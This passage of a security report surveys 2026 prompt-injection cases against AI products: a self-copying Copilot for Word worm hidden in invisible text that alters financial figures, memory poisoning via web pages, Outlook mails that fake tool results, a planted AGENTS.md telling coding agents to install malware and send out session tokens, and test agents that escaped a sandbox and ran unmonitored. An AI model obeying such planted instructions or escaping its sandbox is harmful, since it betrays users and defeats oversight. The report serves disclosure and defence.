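Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos and the exact prompts. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and released its first mitigation on 3 April with a new editing feature, "Edit with Copilot". On 9 April, Måløy verified that his original wording no longer worked, but he got the attack working again that day with new wording and a new task, altering the financial figures. Microsoft then opened a second case.

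The second mitigation, on 14 July, replaced the model behind Copilot for Word with GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy reproduced the whole attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6. He published on 28 July, when the attack still worked with all current mitigations in place. This was 144 days after his report. He had first allowed 90 days but agreed to two extensions.

The first mitigation failed as David C predicted filters against known phrases would. The second reveals more about trained resistance. A newer model may have made the attack harder to write, but Måløy needed at most a day to find wording that worked on GPT-5.6. His experience also shows why published cases are a poor basis for statistics. If he had stopped testing on 9 April, once his original prompt failed, Microsoft would appear to have fixed the flaw in a month.

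Microsoft appears to dispute that the matter is still open. It told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher", according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, but gave no date for a complete fix. Both accounts could be accurate if Microsoft means the particular prompts it received and Måløy means the kind of attack. When the worm became public, The Hacker News found no CVE number or separate Microsoft advisory for it, so administrators had no patch to look for.

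Måløy published before a robust fix existed because organisations can't take precautions against a risk they don't know about. He described the mechanism but withheld the complete prompt. His disclosure doesn't report any use of the attack outside his tests. The self-replicating injections that OpenAI found with GPT-Red appeared only in simulated tasks.

### What limits the worm in Word

The Word worm spreads only when a person uses Copilot to draft or edit a document with an infected file among the sources. Its speed therefore depends on how often people do this, whereas an agent that wakes every half hour could forward a prompt dozens of times a day. In the epidemic models, an outbreak grows only if each infected document leads, on average, to more than one other. A quarterly report is probably a source for a handful of later drafts, but a price list or proposal template might be a source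 for hundreds. Copilot's own search can also add an infected file that nobody chose.

Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, review attachments before using Copilot, and check what Copilot has written before reusing it. The first precaution doesn't help at the second hop, when the infected document comes from a colleague. The other two still apply, but the reviewer has to find text that is invisible on the page. Someone checking a report for errors would normally have no reason to look for it.

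He doubts that better detection could solve the problem, because a model has to read untrusted text to judge whether it is malicious, and by then the text may have influenced the judgement. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, he also says a separate detector would only move the problem to the detector, which would need to be roughly as capable as the model it protects.

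This argument applies to any detector that has to understand the text, but not to rules that ordinary software can check. Word could refuse to save generated text in the same colour as the page, or compare the figures in a draft with those in its sources and show the user every difference. Neither rule depends on how an attacker words the instructions. The first rule would still miss instructions in visible text, for example in a long appendix, and the second would accept a source whose figures were false from the start. Similarly, Microsoft wrote in a June post that "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and that deterministic systems should control access to Copilot's memory.

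### Other routes into Copilot and coding agents

Måløy found two more flaws in Copilot in 2026 and demonstrated both on the product. In the first, a malicious web page could use Copilot's summary function to save an entry in Copilot's memory. The entry persisted across the user's web and work sessions until the user deleted it. Microsoft fixed this flaw for all customers without requiring them to act.

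The second flaw, CVE-2026-55145, affected Outlook. Hidden instructions in an outside email could change the meeting times in Copilot's daily summary or insert internal material into a reply to the attacker. An email could also imitate the result of a tool call and make Copilot falsely report that the organisation was under cyberattack, which could lead an IT department to shut down working systems. The fix works only if the customer has turned on a setting in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, that marks messages from external senders. This presumably lets Copilot identify which messages come from outside, a simple form of provenance.

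Coding agents also read outside text in less obvious places, such as error reports. In June 2026, Tenet Security reported that attackers could plant instructions through error reports in Sentry, a service that collects them from running software. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug would naturally give it the report, but whoever caused the error may have written some of the text.

### Attacks found in use

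AGENTS.md is a text file where developers leave standing instructions for coding agents. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security announced that it had found a malicious one in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious software package and send out session tokens, which let their holder use an account without a password.

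The attack was found in use, but no harm from it has been confirmed. The evidence comes from a single security company, Forever Security, which says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. That leaves open whether an agent had started to follow the file's instructions. The company's researchers could not establish how the file had reached the machine, but they assume a browser downloaded it from a compromised website. They reproduced the attack with both Codex and Claude Code.

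Forever Security attributes this to how the products work and sees nothing for their makers to patch. A browser may save a file to the Downloads folder without asking, and a coding agent started in that folder will treat an AGENTS.md file there as its owner's instructions. The company advises users never to start an agent in the Downloads folder and to leave sandboxes and approval requests on. Those settings matter because the attack relied on the agent installing something from the internet, which the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code both restrict.

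The malicious package was about two years old and came from an earlier campaign, so the attackers had changed only how they delivered it. The file is therefore an example of an injected prompt starting a conventional intrusion. It did not copy itself to other agents.

Attempts are easier to find on sites where agents read each other's posts. On Moltbook, researchers counted 506 posts containing injections in 72 hours. These were attacks in use because other people's agents could read them, but the number of posts doesn't measure how many agents read or obeyed them. In their laboratory imitation of the site, Papadopoulos and colleagues found no prompt that spread through posts alone.

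*Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions an isolation failure from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a filtered sandbox and operated unmonitored for days inside the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident did not begin with an injection from outside.

### Which controls failed and which were absent

The table compares the four prompt-based cases that have enough published detail. The entries for absent controls are partly inferred from how each attack worked.

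| Case | Grade | Control that failed | Control that was absent | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | Injection classifier, link redaction, content security policy and source references | A barrier between outside email and internal files | Aim reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed its servers before disclosure |
| Copilot for Word worm | Demonstration | A block on the original wording, then a newer model | A check for hidden text in finished documents | Each hop needs a person to start a draft or edit |
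| Outlook Copilot flaw | Demonstration | The model's resistance to instructions in mail | A label for outside senders, where the customer had left it off | Måløy reported it privately |
| AGENTS.md file | Attack in use | None that the makers recognise as faulty | A distinction between the owner's instruction files and downloaded ones | Forever Security found the file |

Three of the four controls that failed in EchoLeak tried to recognise an injection, a link or a destination by its form. Repairing such a control covers only the forms its developers know about. Each of the absent controls in the table would have tracked where a piece of text came from or restricted what the product could do with it, functions that perimeter defences also lack.

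The last column is only partly reassuring, because much of the protection in the three Microsoft cases came from researchers who reported what they had found. By Ravia's account, an attacker who discovered EchoLeak first would have met no further obstacle at the customer's end. The Word worm was limited by needing a person at each hop, but that limit disappears if a company lets an agent draft documents on a schedule.

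The example company's mail agent reads suppliers' messages, writes documents without waiting for an employee and saves them where other agents search. The harness could remove invisible text from everything the agent reads and refuse to save a document that contains any. This would stop the Word worm in the form Måløy described. To guard against instructions in visible text, the company would also need lasting taint labels like those in RTW-A.
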